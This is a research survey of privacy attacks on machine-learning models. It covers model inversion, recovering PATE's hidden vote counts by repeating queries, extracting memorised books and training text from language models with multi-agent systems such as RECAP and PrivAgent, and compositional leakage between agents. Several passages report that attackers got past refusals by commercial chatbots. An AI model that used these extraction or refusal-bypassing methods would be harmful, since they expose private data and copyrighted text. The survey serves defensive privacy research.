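Newer attacks need far fewer queries. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that RLB-MI uses 80,000 queries per person, while their own black-box attack uses 3,500. They send 2,500 generated faces to the target and train a student on the answers. The student contains three classifiers that share most of their layers, and a term in the training loss makes their answers differ more. They then invert the student without querying the target, and refine the result for each person with 1,000 queries to the target. The initial 2,500 queries are reused for every person, so attacking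 50 people takes 52,500 queries, compared with 4 million for RLB-MI. At the $0.001 per call they quote for commercial face recognition, that would cost about $53 instead of $4,000. In most of their tests, the attack was also more accurate than earlier black-box attacks, though the results varied with the choice of student.

Li and colleagues didn't test the two-agent attack. *PPO-MI* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 79.7% with a single reinforcement-learning agent and fewer queries than existing methods. The case for a second attacking agent therefore looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for an attacker who pays for queries.

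### How far to trust the scores

All these accuracy figures come from a second classifier that decides whether a reconstruction shows the right person or digit. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be badly misleading for faces. A classifier can label an image as the right person even when it doesn't resemble them, and a second classifier often does the same if both were trained for the same task on the same data.

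Ho and colleagues re-tested 27 attack set-ups by asking Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google, to compare each reconstruction with real photographs of the person. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini correctly accepted about 94% of matches and rejected about 96% of non-matches. By this measure, every attack succeeded less than 80% of the time, although several had scored over 90% on the old measure. In one case accuracy fell from 91% to 28%. As a check, the researchers gave the reconstructions that had failed in one set-up back to the evaluation classifier, which accepted 89% of them as the target person but under 1% of randomly chosen photographs of other people.

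This may or may not weaken the case for pooling. Requiring several models to agree removes images that fool only one of them. But an image that five classifiers accept may also be more likely to fool a sixth, which would raise the score without revealing more about anyone. Some evidence suggests that part of the gain is real. Ho and colleagues re-tested the method that combines the better loss with the three students, and Gemini judged it successful 79.8% of the time on one target, compared with 66.7% for KED-MI. They didn't test the students separately from the loss.

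Neither ensemble inversion nor the two-agent attack was among the 27 set-ups, but Wang and Kurz did their own check. They measured the distance from each reconstructed face to the nearest real training image, using features from their evaluation classifier and then from a network trained on everyday objects. Attacking five models instead of one cut the distance by 38% on the first measure but only 3% on the second. A network trained on objects may not measure similarity between faces well, so this doesn't refute the gain, but it suggests that the jump from 68.3% to 89.4% overstates how much closer the images came to the real photographs.

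Bao and colleagues count a reconstruction as a success only if both the target and the evaluation classifier assign it to the intended class. This is stricter than the usual rule, but an image that both misclassify still counts. Li and colleagues found that some of RLB-MI's high-scoring images were seriously distorted. The two-agent attack could have the same weakness, since it also optimizes for a high probability from the target. However, it produced the closest pixel match in most of its tests, so its lead over the other attacks may be real even if its success rates are too high.

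### Comparing a model's versions

Successive versions of one model are perhaps the easiest group of related models to obtain. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing is Everything* that some commercial providers let customers query dated versions separately. An attacker can then look for what changed between versions instead of what they agree on. Bao and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind by Salem and colleagues (2020), which targets newly added training data by comparing a model's outputs on the same inputs before and after an update.

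Deleting data can expose it in the same way. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to remove her notes, and the clinic retrains its model from scratch without them. Privacy researchers call this exact unlearning and generally treat it as the safest way to delete. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that it can help an attacker who has access to both versions. Strictly, theirs is training-data extraction from language models and not inversion, but it is a clear case of two models revealing more than one. For each possible next word, the attack computes a score *q* from the old model's probability and the new model's:

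$$\ln q=\ln p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\ln p_{\text{old}}-\ln p_{\text{new}})$$

With *w* above 1, the score favours words that became less likely after the deletion. Suppose the old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.4 and the new one gives it 0.1, while both give "asthma" 0.5. The old model alone would choose "asthma". With *w* = 2, "diabetes" scores 1.6 and "asthma" 0.5, so the attack chooses "diabetes". The attack considers only words to which the old model gives a reasonably high probability, which keeps the text coherent.

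Wu and colleagues gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. On one benchmark with Phi-1.5, a small language model, the new version alone reproduced 0.4% of the passages, the old version alone 10.1%, and the two together 22.4%. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the old version alone reproduced 38.4% and both together 43.8%. The gain shrank when they trained the old model for longer, because it had already memorised more of the text. The attack needs either the models' parameters or their raw scores for possible next words, so someone who sees only the finished text couldn't use it directly.

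An attacker with both sets of parameters can also use the difference between them. *WARP* (2025) describes an attack on approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model instead of retraining it. The attack treats the change in parameters as a trace of the deleted record, filters out the part due to the data the owner kept, and searches for an input that would account for the rest.

Black-box access to successive versions of a model can reveal when someone's data was used to train it. Fu and colleagues query each version about the same record and train a network to infer from the sequence of probabilities when the record entered and left the training data. This is membership inference and doesn't reconstruct the data, but the timing can be sensitive. If a service trains on recent user queries, the dates could show when a user was asking about an illness. Comparing only two versions at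 a time can give impossible histories, such as a record leaving before it has entered. Using the whole series avoids them.

A provider could withdraw old versions to make such comparisons harder. The attack cannot reveal data that was added and then removed between two versions the attacker queried. But as Wu and colleagues note, an attacker may have saved the old model's outputs before the deletion, and withdrawing the model does not affect those.

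## Can repeated queries expose the votes behind an ensemble's answer?

An attacker can pool several models' answers only if those answers are visible, and many systems release only a combined result. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known design of this kind, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), to protect the training data. In PATE, several models vote on a label, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the winning label. In 2022, a group that again included Papernot showed that someone who repeats the same query often enough can work out the votes.

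### How PATE works

Suppose 250 hospitals each train a diagnostic model on their own patients, and no patient has attended more than one of them. In PATE these models are the teachers. (A single owner can also split one dataset into 250 parts and train a teacher on each.) A doctor submits a patient's record, and each teacher votes for a diagnosis. If *h_i* teachers vote for diagnosis *i*, the system returns

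$$\arg\max_i\left\{h_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\right\}$$

The ensemble adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every diagnosis's vote count and names the diagnosis with the highest total. The 2016 version of PATE used Laplace noise. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values, so the ensemble more often names the diagnosis that actually got the most votes, for the same loss of privacy.

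The protection comes from keeping the teachers' data separate. Alice's record can influence only one teacher, so removing it changes at most one vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 easily hides a change that small. But each answer still reveals a little, and the losses add up. Papernot and colleagues bound the total for *M* answers by

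$$\varepsilon=\frac{M\lambda}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda-1}$$

where δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails and λ is any number above 1, chosen to make ε as small as possible. With σ = 40 and δ = 1 in 100,000, 1,000 answers cost at most ε ≈ 6.0.

The privacy loss is much lower when the teachers agree, because the noise then almost never changes the winner, no matter how any one teacher votes. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the 2016 analysis gives ε ≈ 26 for 1,000 answers if it ignores agreement and 8.19 if it takes agreement into account. The system keeps a running total of the loss and stops answering when it reaches a limit, called the privacy budget.

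### Recovering the votes

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack, in which the attacker submits the same record many times. The teachers vote the same way each time, but the noise changes, so the winning label varies. How often each label wins depends on the vote counts.

Say there are only two possible answers, "diabetes" and "no diabetes", and the teachers split 150 to 100. Both counts carry noise, so the noise in the gap between them has a standard deviation of 40√2, or about 56.6. Writing *g* for the gap and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the majority label wins with probability

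$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\sigma\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For a gap of 50 votes, *p* is about 81%. An attacker who sees "diabetes" in 812 of 1,000 answers can put 0.812 into the second formula and get a gap of 50. Since there are 250 votes in total, the counts must be 150 and 100. The standard error of the observed share is about 1.2 percentage points, or about 2.6 votes in the gap.

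With more than two labels, no simple formula turns the shares back into votes. Wang and colleagues derive the probability that each label wins for any set of counts, start from equal counts, and adjust them by gradient descent until the predicted shares match the observed ones. The shares depend only on the differences between counts, so adding ten votes to every label would leave them unchanged. The attacker therefore needs the number of teachers to determine the total, and also needs σ, which PATE treats as public.

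### How accurate is the attack?

Wang and colleagues simulated the attack on vote counts that Papernot's group had published for 250 teachers and ten labels. They sampled 15 sets of counts from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 15 from SVHN, with equal numbers from queries with high, medium and low agreement. They set σ to 40 and stopped at the privacy budgets from the 2018 paper, ε = 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the attack assigned 11% of the votes to the wrong label on MNIST and 5% on SVHN, or roughly 28 and 13 of the 250 votes.

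Those errors look less impressive next to a crude guess, though the attack still more than halves the guess's error on both datasets. An attacker who gave all 250 votes to the winning label would have been wrong about 28% of the votes on the MNIST samples and 11% on the SVHN samples. The teachers were unanimous in the five SVHN samples with the highest agreement, so the guess is exactly right for those.

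In a second test, the attacker could make 10,000 queries with no privacy budget to limit them. The error was often as low as 3%, with a privacy loss of roughly ε = 1 to 12. Wang and colleagues call 10,000 a moderate number, similar to what a legitimate customer needs to label data for training a student model. That holds for one task in the 2018 paper, recognising 150 symbols, where the student used 10,762 answers. But the MNIST student needed only 286 and the SVHN student 3,098, so on simple tasks a provider could set a much lower query cap without hurting such customers.

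Surprisingly, the attack usually became more accurate as Wang and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 40 to 100. With too little noise, the same label wins every time and the attacker learns nothing about the others. The two-label example shows that adding noise helps the attacker only up to a point.

| σ | Majority label wins | Standard error of the gap after 1,000 answers | Upper bound on ε |
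|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.98% | Usually no estimate | 31.5 |
| 20 | 96.1% | 2.1 votes | 13.2 |
| 40 | 81.2% | 2.6 votes | 6.0 |
| 100 | 63.8% | 5.7 votes | 2.2 |
| 400 | 53.5% | 22.5 votes | 0.5 |

(The bound on ε ignores agreement between teachers, so the real cost at σ = 10 is much lower than 31.5.)

At σ = 10, there is about an 82% chance that all 1,000 answers are the same. The attacker does best when σ is about 0.45 times the gap, which is 22 here but 90 for a gap of 200 votes. The winner led by more than 100 votes in 28 of the 30 samples, which probably explains why extra noise helped the attacker. When Wang and colleagues tried σ = 400 on one SVHN sample, the error rose again. More noise therefore helps the attacker when votes are lopsided and noise levels are ordinary, but not in general. The more robust conclusion is that ε doesn't measure how well the votes are hidden, since the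 bound on ε falls by more than half between σ = 20 and σ = 40 while the attacker's error barely changes.

### What the votes reveal about a person

A divided vote can indicate that the person in the query belongs to a small group. Teachers that were each trained on only a few members of the group learn different accidental patterns, so they disagree about new members.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the Adult census data by training 250 teachers to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They removed the columns on education and tried to identify people with PhDs, who make up about 1% of the data. Each teacher had about 130 training records, which on average included one or two PhD holders. The attacker guessed "PhD" whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed. In a test set with equal numbers of PhD holders and others, 75% of these guesses were right.

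This is a weak signal. A precision of 75% on a balanced set means the rule flags PhD holders three times as often as other people. In the full population, where one person in a hundred has a PhD, about 3% of the people it flags would have one. Teachers also disagree about anyone whose income is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues then ran the whole attack on 20 people, recovering the votes from noisy answers within a budget of ε = 1.9, and got similar results. This suggests the recovered votes are accurate enough for the attack, although 20 people is a small test.

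### Why the privacy guarantee still holds

Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about any one training record. In the 150 to 100 example, removing Alice's record could shift at most one vote, making the count 149 to 101, and "diabetes" would then win 80.2% of the time instead of 81.2%. After 1,000 answers, the attacker's standard error is still larger than that difference. Narrowing the error to half a vote would take about 27,000 answers, and by then the bound on ε would be about 45, which guarantees almost no protection. The attacker can therefore learn roughly how the teachers voted long before learning whether Alice's record affected the vote.

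The PhD holders in the test were also not in the training data. The attacker queried the ensemble about them and needed the rest of each person's record to do so. A pattern across all 250 teachers gave them away, and no single training record could have caused that pattern. Wang's (2024) master's thesis, also titled *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, makes a similar point, that the standard guarantee covers individual contributions but not membership of a minority group. Wang and colleagues fairly call this a privacy problem, but the problem is with what people expect from the guarantee, not with the proof.

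Repeated queries also leak information about the training records, within the limit that ε sets. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) measured membership inference against PATE. Repeating a single query leaked much more than sending an ordinary mix of queries, which leaked almost nothing. Each answer revealed so little that the researchers needed about 100 million simulated trials per query to measure the leakage.

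They also tested PromptPATE, in which the teachers are copies of one language model whose prompts contain different private examples. Of these systems, it most resembles a panel of language-model agents, and it leaked the most, nearly as much as theory allows. Each of its teachers relies on a single private example, so changing that example can reliably flip the teacher's vote. A PATE teacher learns from many randomly assigned records, so its vote is much harder for an attacker to control.

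### Remedies and their costs

A privacy budget limits how precisely an attacker can recover the votes, but it doesn't keep them secret. Under the simple bound, a budget of 1.97 allows about 124 answers to the 150-to-100 query. The attacker can then estimate the votes with a standard error of about seven, which is small enough to show that the teachers are divided. Opening more accounts wouldn't help if the system counts every answer against one budget, as it must because customers could share what they learn. But one attacker can then use up the budget and leave every other customer without answers.

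The most direct defence is to cache the system's first reply to each query and return it whenever the query is repeated. The attacker then gets one noisy answer instead of 1,000. All accounts must share the cache, or ten accounts would receive ten independent answers. Caching also makes mistakes permanent, and in the example the stored answer has a 19% chance of being the minority's. The provider also has to keep a record of the queries, which in a hospital would itself be sensitive data.

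Wang and colleagues note that caching is impossible where cryptography hides the queries from the system, and that an attacker could get around it by altering the record slightly. In his thesis, Wang suggests grouping similar queries and limiting the number from each group, but he expects attackers to adapt, and he tests neither the defence nor the adapted attacks. He also writes in the abstract that the attack becomes drastically stronger if the attacker controls some of the teachers, but the thesis reports no experiment on that.

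A system can also refuse to answer when the teachers disagree. The 2018 version of PATE adds noise to the highest count and answers only if the result passes a threshold. This saves privacy budget and avoids many wrong answers, but patients from small groups may be refused more often. How often the system refuses also reveals information about the votes. With the MNIST settings, a threshold of 200 and noise with a standard deviation of 150, the system would answer the 150 to 100 query about 37% of the time and a unanimous one about 63% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, an attacker could estimate the highest count to within about six votes from the refusals alone.

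The original design avoids most of the problem by keeping the teachers away from customers. The owner has the teachers label a fixed number of public examples, trains a student on the labels and lets customers query only the student. Customers' queries then use up no more of the privacy budget, and a student with no added noise gives the same answer every time. This design needs suitable public data and loses some accuracy. On MNIST the student scored 98.5%, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy. The gap was larger on the 150 symbols, where the scores were 75.5% and 82.2%. Many uses of PATE work this way. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), for example, describes methods that use the teachers' noisy output to help train a generator of synthetic data. The attack matters mainly for services that let customers query the teachers directly, and Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) write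 in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* that private prediction of this kind has seen limited adoption.

Zhu and colleagues propose a replacement that can answer far more queries. The owner trains 128 models on different random halves of the data and secretly picks one to answer. The noise added to the answer depends on how much the 128 models disagree about the query and on what earlier answers have revealed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the system was 87.79% accurate. After a million queries, membership inference would be right at most 51.08% of the time, versus 50% for random guessing.

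This guarantee also covers only the training data. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, a unanimous answer gets no noise, but at that setting the noise overwhelms the answer if even one of the 128 models disagrees. Unless the system also caches its answers, someone could still repeat a query to find out whether the models agree about a patient.

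## Do several attacking agents extract more memorised text from a language model?

An attacker can extract more of the text that a language model has memorised by sending it more queries. The attacker can also use several agents to write the queries, check the replies and try again, but there is much less evidence that using several agents helps. RECAP, a system that divides the work among agents, needs a copy of the text it is meant to extract.

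### Memorised passages and how researchers score them

A language model writes one token at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. Training raises the probability of whatever came next in the training data. If a passage appears there many times, the model may give nearly every token in it a high probability. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that larger models memorise more, and that extraction gets easier when a passage appears more often in training or when the prompt supplies more of the text before it.

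The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens *y*₁ to *y_ℓ*:

$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell}q(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 50-token passage 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so only 0.5% of the time. A model can therefore have memorised a passage that almost never appears in its output.

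The usual test for memorisation gives a model the first half of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In its strictest form, the test accepts only an exact copy. Researchers usually run it once, with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The test requires the first half of the passage, which most attackers don't have. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the amount of text that real attacks extract as a loose lower bound on what the model has memorised.

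Overlap scores give partial credit. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and scales its length to a number between 0 and 1. If an original and a copy have ten words each and share eight of them in order, the score is 0.8. Partial credit is useful for long passages, where one changed word would make a copy fail the strict test. But two independent descriptions of the same scene also share many words, so a middling score is weak evidence of memorisation.

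### Why more attempts find more text

A single greedy attempt can miss a lot. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate the chance that a passage appears at least once in *n* attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

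$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The paper's main example is a passage that greedy decoding never reproduces. The model ranks the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the passage's second half, but only second for the next one. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there and then diverges from the original. When the model instead samples at random from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it reproduces the whole second half 16.2% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 83% with ten attempts and 95% with 17.

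Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter version, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. More attempts can't exceed these limits, because this kind of sampling never picks a token outside the 40 most likely. Sampling is worse than greedy decoding for someone who needs reliable results from few queries. If an email counts only when it is 99.9% certain to appear, sampling from the smaller model takes about 170 attempts per email to match the greedy result.

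Only the total number of attempts matters here, not how many agents share them. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. Under greedy decoding, or if the provider caches replies, every repeat gives the same answer, so further attempts add nothing. It is also a mistake to apply the formula to the average *p* of a group of passages. Suppose half the passages have *p* = 0.2 and the model can never produce the rest. The average *p* is 0.1, so the formula gives an 88% chance of success after 20 attempts, but the attacker will never get more than half the passages.

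Varying the query can help. Suppose one query extracts a passage 20% of the time, another never does, and the attacker can't tell which is which. Picking one at random and sending it 20 times succeeds 49% of the time, while sending each of them ten times succeeds 89% of the time. Several agents might produce more varied queries, but one agent with a list of queries might do the same. An agent could also use each reply to write a better query, which would raise *p* as the attack goes on. This use of feedback is the best argument for using attacking agents at all, and both RECAP and PrivAgent depend on it.

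### From short passages to whole books

Early attacks used a single attacker. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and used membership inference to pick out the parts that probably came from its training data. Nasr and colleagues, who extracted the 10,000 passages from ChatGPT, had no access to its training data, so they used a large dataset as a substitute and counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in that dataset.

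More recent studies have extracted entire books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests models whose parameters anyone can download. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a short passage from its opening. That experiment used a search method that requires the model's probabilities, which customers of a commercial service usually can't see.

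Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that customers can sometimes extract memorised text too. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and kept asking for more. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. By this measure they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and getting past the refusals took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

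These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they don't show which model leaks most. Most experiments across the thirteen books tested recovered 10% or less of the text, and newer models have since replaced all four. Still, one patient attacker can sometimes extract a whole book, which leaves little for extra agents to add in those cases.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports similarly high numbers from a method that pools many more responses. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on 81 others. They prompted the models with a summary of each excerpt, collected 100 samples per excerpt, and counted every word of the book that fell within a match of at least five words in any sample. By this measure, the models covered up to 85–90% of a book.

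### Pooling also multiplies coincidences

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measure is invalid. Cooper co-wrote both of the other book studies and so has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, but the central objection is sound. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can easily be coincidences. Repeated sampling makes both coincidences and real extraction more likely. If a five-word phrase has a 1% chance of appearing by accident in one sample, it has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of 100.

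In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single sample matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. The summaries in the prompts make coverage even weaker evidence of memorisation. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to a marsh at night, a capable model may well write a sentence that matches the book even if it hasn't memorised the text. The researchers discounted five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't exclude matches that a model produces by rearranging the summary's words.

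Some of the extraction is certainly real, since the longest match in a single sample was around 460 words. But the researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. They did fine-tune GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, and it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no match longer than 18 words.

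Even long matches can mislead if the text is predictable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as runs of dates, the alphabet and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for passages that a small open model could complete exactly and found many software licences and other boilerplate.

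Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a general remedy, which is to compare the suspected passage with many comparable passages that the model can't have seen. They compute the probability of each passage, using the same kind of prompt for all of them, and accept a claim of memorisation only if the suspected passage is more probable than nearly all the others. With 999 unseen passages and an allowed false-positive rate of 1%, its probability must exceed the tenth-highest among them.

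One test compared how often OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, completed Wikipedia passages from its training data and passages it had never seen. When only ten tokens had to match, it completed unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Hayes and colleagues had earlier run a looser check on repeated sampling. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of emails outside the training data. The unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset and weren't closely matched to Enron's, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

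A matched comparison can also detect memorisation that no attacker could exploit. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, a 50-token passage counted as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. If a million agents each sent a million queries, they would have about a one in 100 million chance of seeing a memorised passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

### RECAP: feedback on each attempt

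*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. One agent splits a book into scenes and summarises each. The target model receives the summary, the characters' names and the scene's first sentence, and tries to reproduce the scene. Another agent checks whether the target refused. A feedback agent, normally GPT-4.1, then compares the attempt with the original and lists what is missing, invented or out of order. Its instructions forbid quoting the original. The target tries again with this list, for up to five rounds.

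Duarte and colleagues tested four targets (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7) on 15 public-domain and 15 copyrighted books. These are the average ROUGE-L scores:

| What the target received | Public-domain books | Copyrighted books |
|---|---|---|
| Opening text only | 0.133 | 0.088 |
| Summary | 0.393 | 0.258 |
| Summary, with refusals overcome | 0.509 | 0.366 |
| All of this plus feedback (RECAP) | 0.621 | 0.460 |

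The RECAP paper reports that its method scores 0.460 on copyrighted books, 78% higher than the best earlier method's 0.258. More than half of that gain comes from overcoming refusals. Feedback raises the score by 26%, from 0.366 to 0.460.

Even this 26% may not all be due to the feedback, because the baselines made one real attempt at each scene, while RECAP could make several. On the first Harry Potter book with DeepSeek-V3, RECAP cost about $2.00, compared with $0.87 for the summary method and $0.07 for the opening text alone. A fair baseline would give the target as many attempts as RECAP does, without feedback, and keep the best result. It would need some randomness or varied prompts, since RECAP's settings make repeated attempts nearly identical. One extra attempt might be enough for a useful test. With DeepSeek-V3, nearly all the improvement came in the first round of feedback, and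 almost half the scenes didn't improve.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs the original book to produce both the summaries and the feedback. An author could use it to check whether a model has memorised a novel, as Duarte and colleagues suggest, but someone who has never seen a clinic's notes couldn't use it to extract them.

Because the feedback agent has the original, its hints could also give away part of the text. Duarte and colleagues tested for this with five novels published in 2025, after the models were trained. They looked for matching 40-token passages, allowing up to five wrong tokens, and found at most one per book and model, compared with thousands in the other books. So the hints alone aren't enough to reproduce a book. They might still help a model that has partly memorised one, which a test on novels entirely new to the model can't rule out.

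To check that case, Duarte and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, review the hints for the first Harry Potter book. It flagged 6.2% of the summaries and 4.0% of the feedback as too detailed. RECAP had extracted about 3,000 passages of that book from Claude 3.7, and discarding a tenth of them would still leave over 2,500. The check covers one book and relies on one model's judgement, but one of their examples also suggests the wording comes from the target. In a scene from *Around the World in Eighty Days*, the feedback mentioned that the attempt had left out a character's memories of a brief stay in Paris. The target's next attempt included the exact times of that stay and the names of two railway stations, none of which were in the feedback. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.93.

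False positives may also come from text that the attacking agents have memorised themselves. GPT-4.1 can reproduce parts of many of these books. That matters little in RECAP, where the feedback agent has the original, but it could matter much more in a system whose agents work without the original. Testing on unseen documents wouldn't expose the problem, because they are new to the attacking agents as well as to the target. Researchers would have to run the attacking agents without the target and discount whatever text they could still produce.

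Most of the books in these tests are also famous. When Duarte and colleagues ran RECAP on five obscure public-domain books with GPT-4.1, they extracted far fewer passages. Patients' notes would probably be more like the obscure books, since few notes appear many times in training data.

### PrivAgent: an attacker that learns

*PrivAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a single attacking agent, so its results can't show whether a second would help, but they do show how much an attacker can gain by learning from earlier replies. The agent is a small open model, Llama 3 8B, trained by reinforcement learning to write queries. At first, the agent earns a reward whenever the target's output matches something in the target's training data, which identifies passages the target is likely to reproduce. In a second stage, the reward rises as the output gets closer to a selected passage.

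Nie and colleagues targeted OLMo because their method needs searchable training data to compute the rewards. They compared the agent with its own starting prompt and with two fixed prompts from earlier work. Each method had 20,000 queries, and the agent's total included those it used in training, which makes the comparison fairer than RECAP's. The fixed prompts succeeded on 0.04% and 0.1% of queries, and the starting prompt on 0.1%. The agent succeeded on 0.2% after the first stage and 5.9% after both.

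But the success rate counts matching outputs, not distinct passages. Nearly all the gain came in the second stage, when the agent concentrated on selected passages, so many of the 1,180 outputs may contain the same text. An attacker trying to recover as much training data as possible would gain more from 20 different passages than from 1,180 copies of one.

The reward also depends on how closely the output matches the passage, with no penalty for a query that already contains part of it. Cooper and colleagues found a related problem in a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text. On Llama 2 13B, the method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. A learning attacker like PrivAgent's therefore needs a similar control, in which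 researchers give it the same amount of training to extract documents that the target has never seen.

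## Can private facts be assembled from answers that are each harmless?

Answers that are each harmless alone can together reveal a private fact that agents hold in their context or memory. This is called compositional leakage. When researchers deliberately split facts between agents, an attacking agent reassembled them about two-thirds of the time. In more ordinary tasks, a search of nearly 173,000 pairs of agents found no confirmed case of compositional leakage, and agents leaked private details far more often by simply repeating them. Most of these experiments used invented records, and none recovered training data.

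### Joining two answers

Suppose an online pharmacy has two agents. The accounts agent matches customer numbers to names, and the orders agent matches the same numbers to purchases.

| Customer number | Accounts agent's answer | Orders agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Priya | Sunscreen |
| 102 | John | Blood pressure monitor |
| 103 | Mei | Toothpaste |
| 104 | Omar | Vitamins |

Suppose an attacker knows the four customers but not their customer numbers, and wants to know who bought the monitor. If all four are equally likely, the attacker lacks two bits of information. The orders agent's answer identifies the buyer only as customer 102, who could be any of the four, and the accounts agent's answer contains no purchases. Each answer alone therefore reveals zero bits about who the buyer is, but together they reveal both bits.

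Lahjouji and Colaco use "inference" for deducing an unstated fact from a single answer and "composition" for deducing one from two or more. Alice's employer had to guess which anonymised records were hers, but here the customer number matches the answers exactly. The pharmacy could prevent the join by giving each agent a different set of customer numbers. But warning John about a recall of the monitor requires the same join, so a good defence has to stop harmful joins while still allowing useful ones.

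### How often does the attack work?

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this on 119 invented scenarios. In each, several defending agents hold separate tables, none of which contains the target fact. One scenario resembles the pharmacy but adds an agent that holds insurance claims. Combining its table with the other two shows that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests he is worried about having one. Patil and colleagues paired sensitive targets like this with benign ones that also require combining tables.

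The attacking agent runs on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and questions the defending agents one at a time. It starts with a correct plan that lists which agents to ask and what to ask for. The test therefore measures whether the defending agents reveal the pieces of information and whether the attacker can combine them, but not whether the attacker could have devised the plan itself.

In the baseline test, the defending agents reasoned step by step but didn't know which combinations were sensitive. The attacker inferred the sensitive fact 68.9% of the time when these agents ran on Qwen3-32B, 65.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.5% on GPT-5.

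Patil and colleagues report that the Qwen agents blocked 31.1% of attacks, but they count every failed attack as blocked, which probably overstates how well the agents resisted. Benign requests and attacks succeeded at the same rate, 68.9% for Qwen and 65.9% for Gemini, so these agents don't seem to have treated the two differently. If failures were unrelated to sensitivity, about 21.4% of Qwen's pairs would combine a successful benign request with a failed attack, close to the reported 21.7%. Most of the failures were therefore probably ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong lookup. Only GPT-5 clearly withheld information from attackers, since benign requests to it succeeded 63.6% of the time.

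### What do the defences cost?

The simplest defence gives each agent a list of the combinations that nobody should be able to complete. A second version adds a record of earlier questions. Another, which Patil and colleagues call the theory-of-mind defence, also has the agent estimate what the asker already knows and wants to find out, and refuse if the questions seem to be leading to a forbidden combination.

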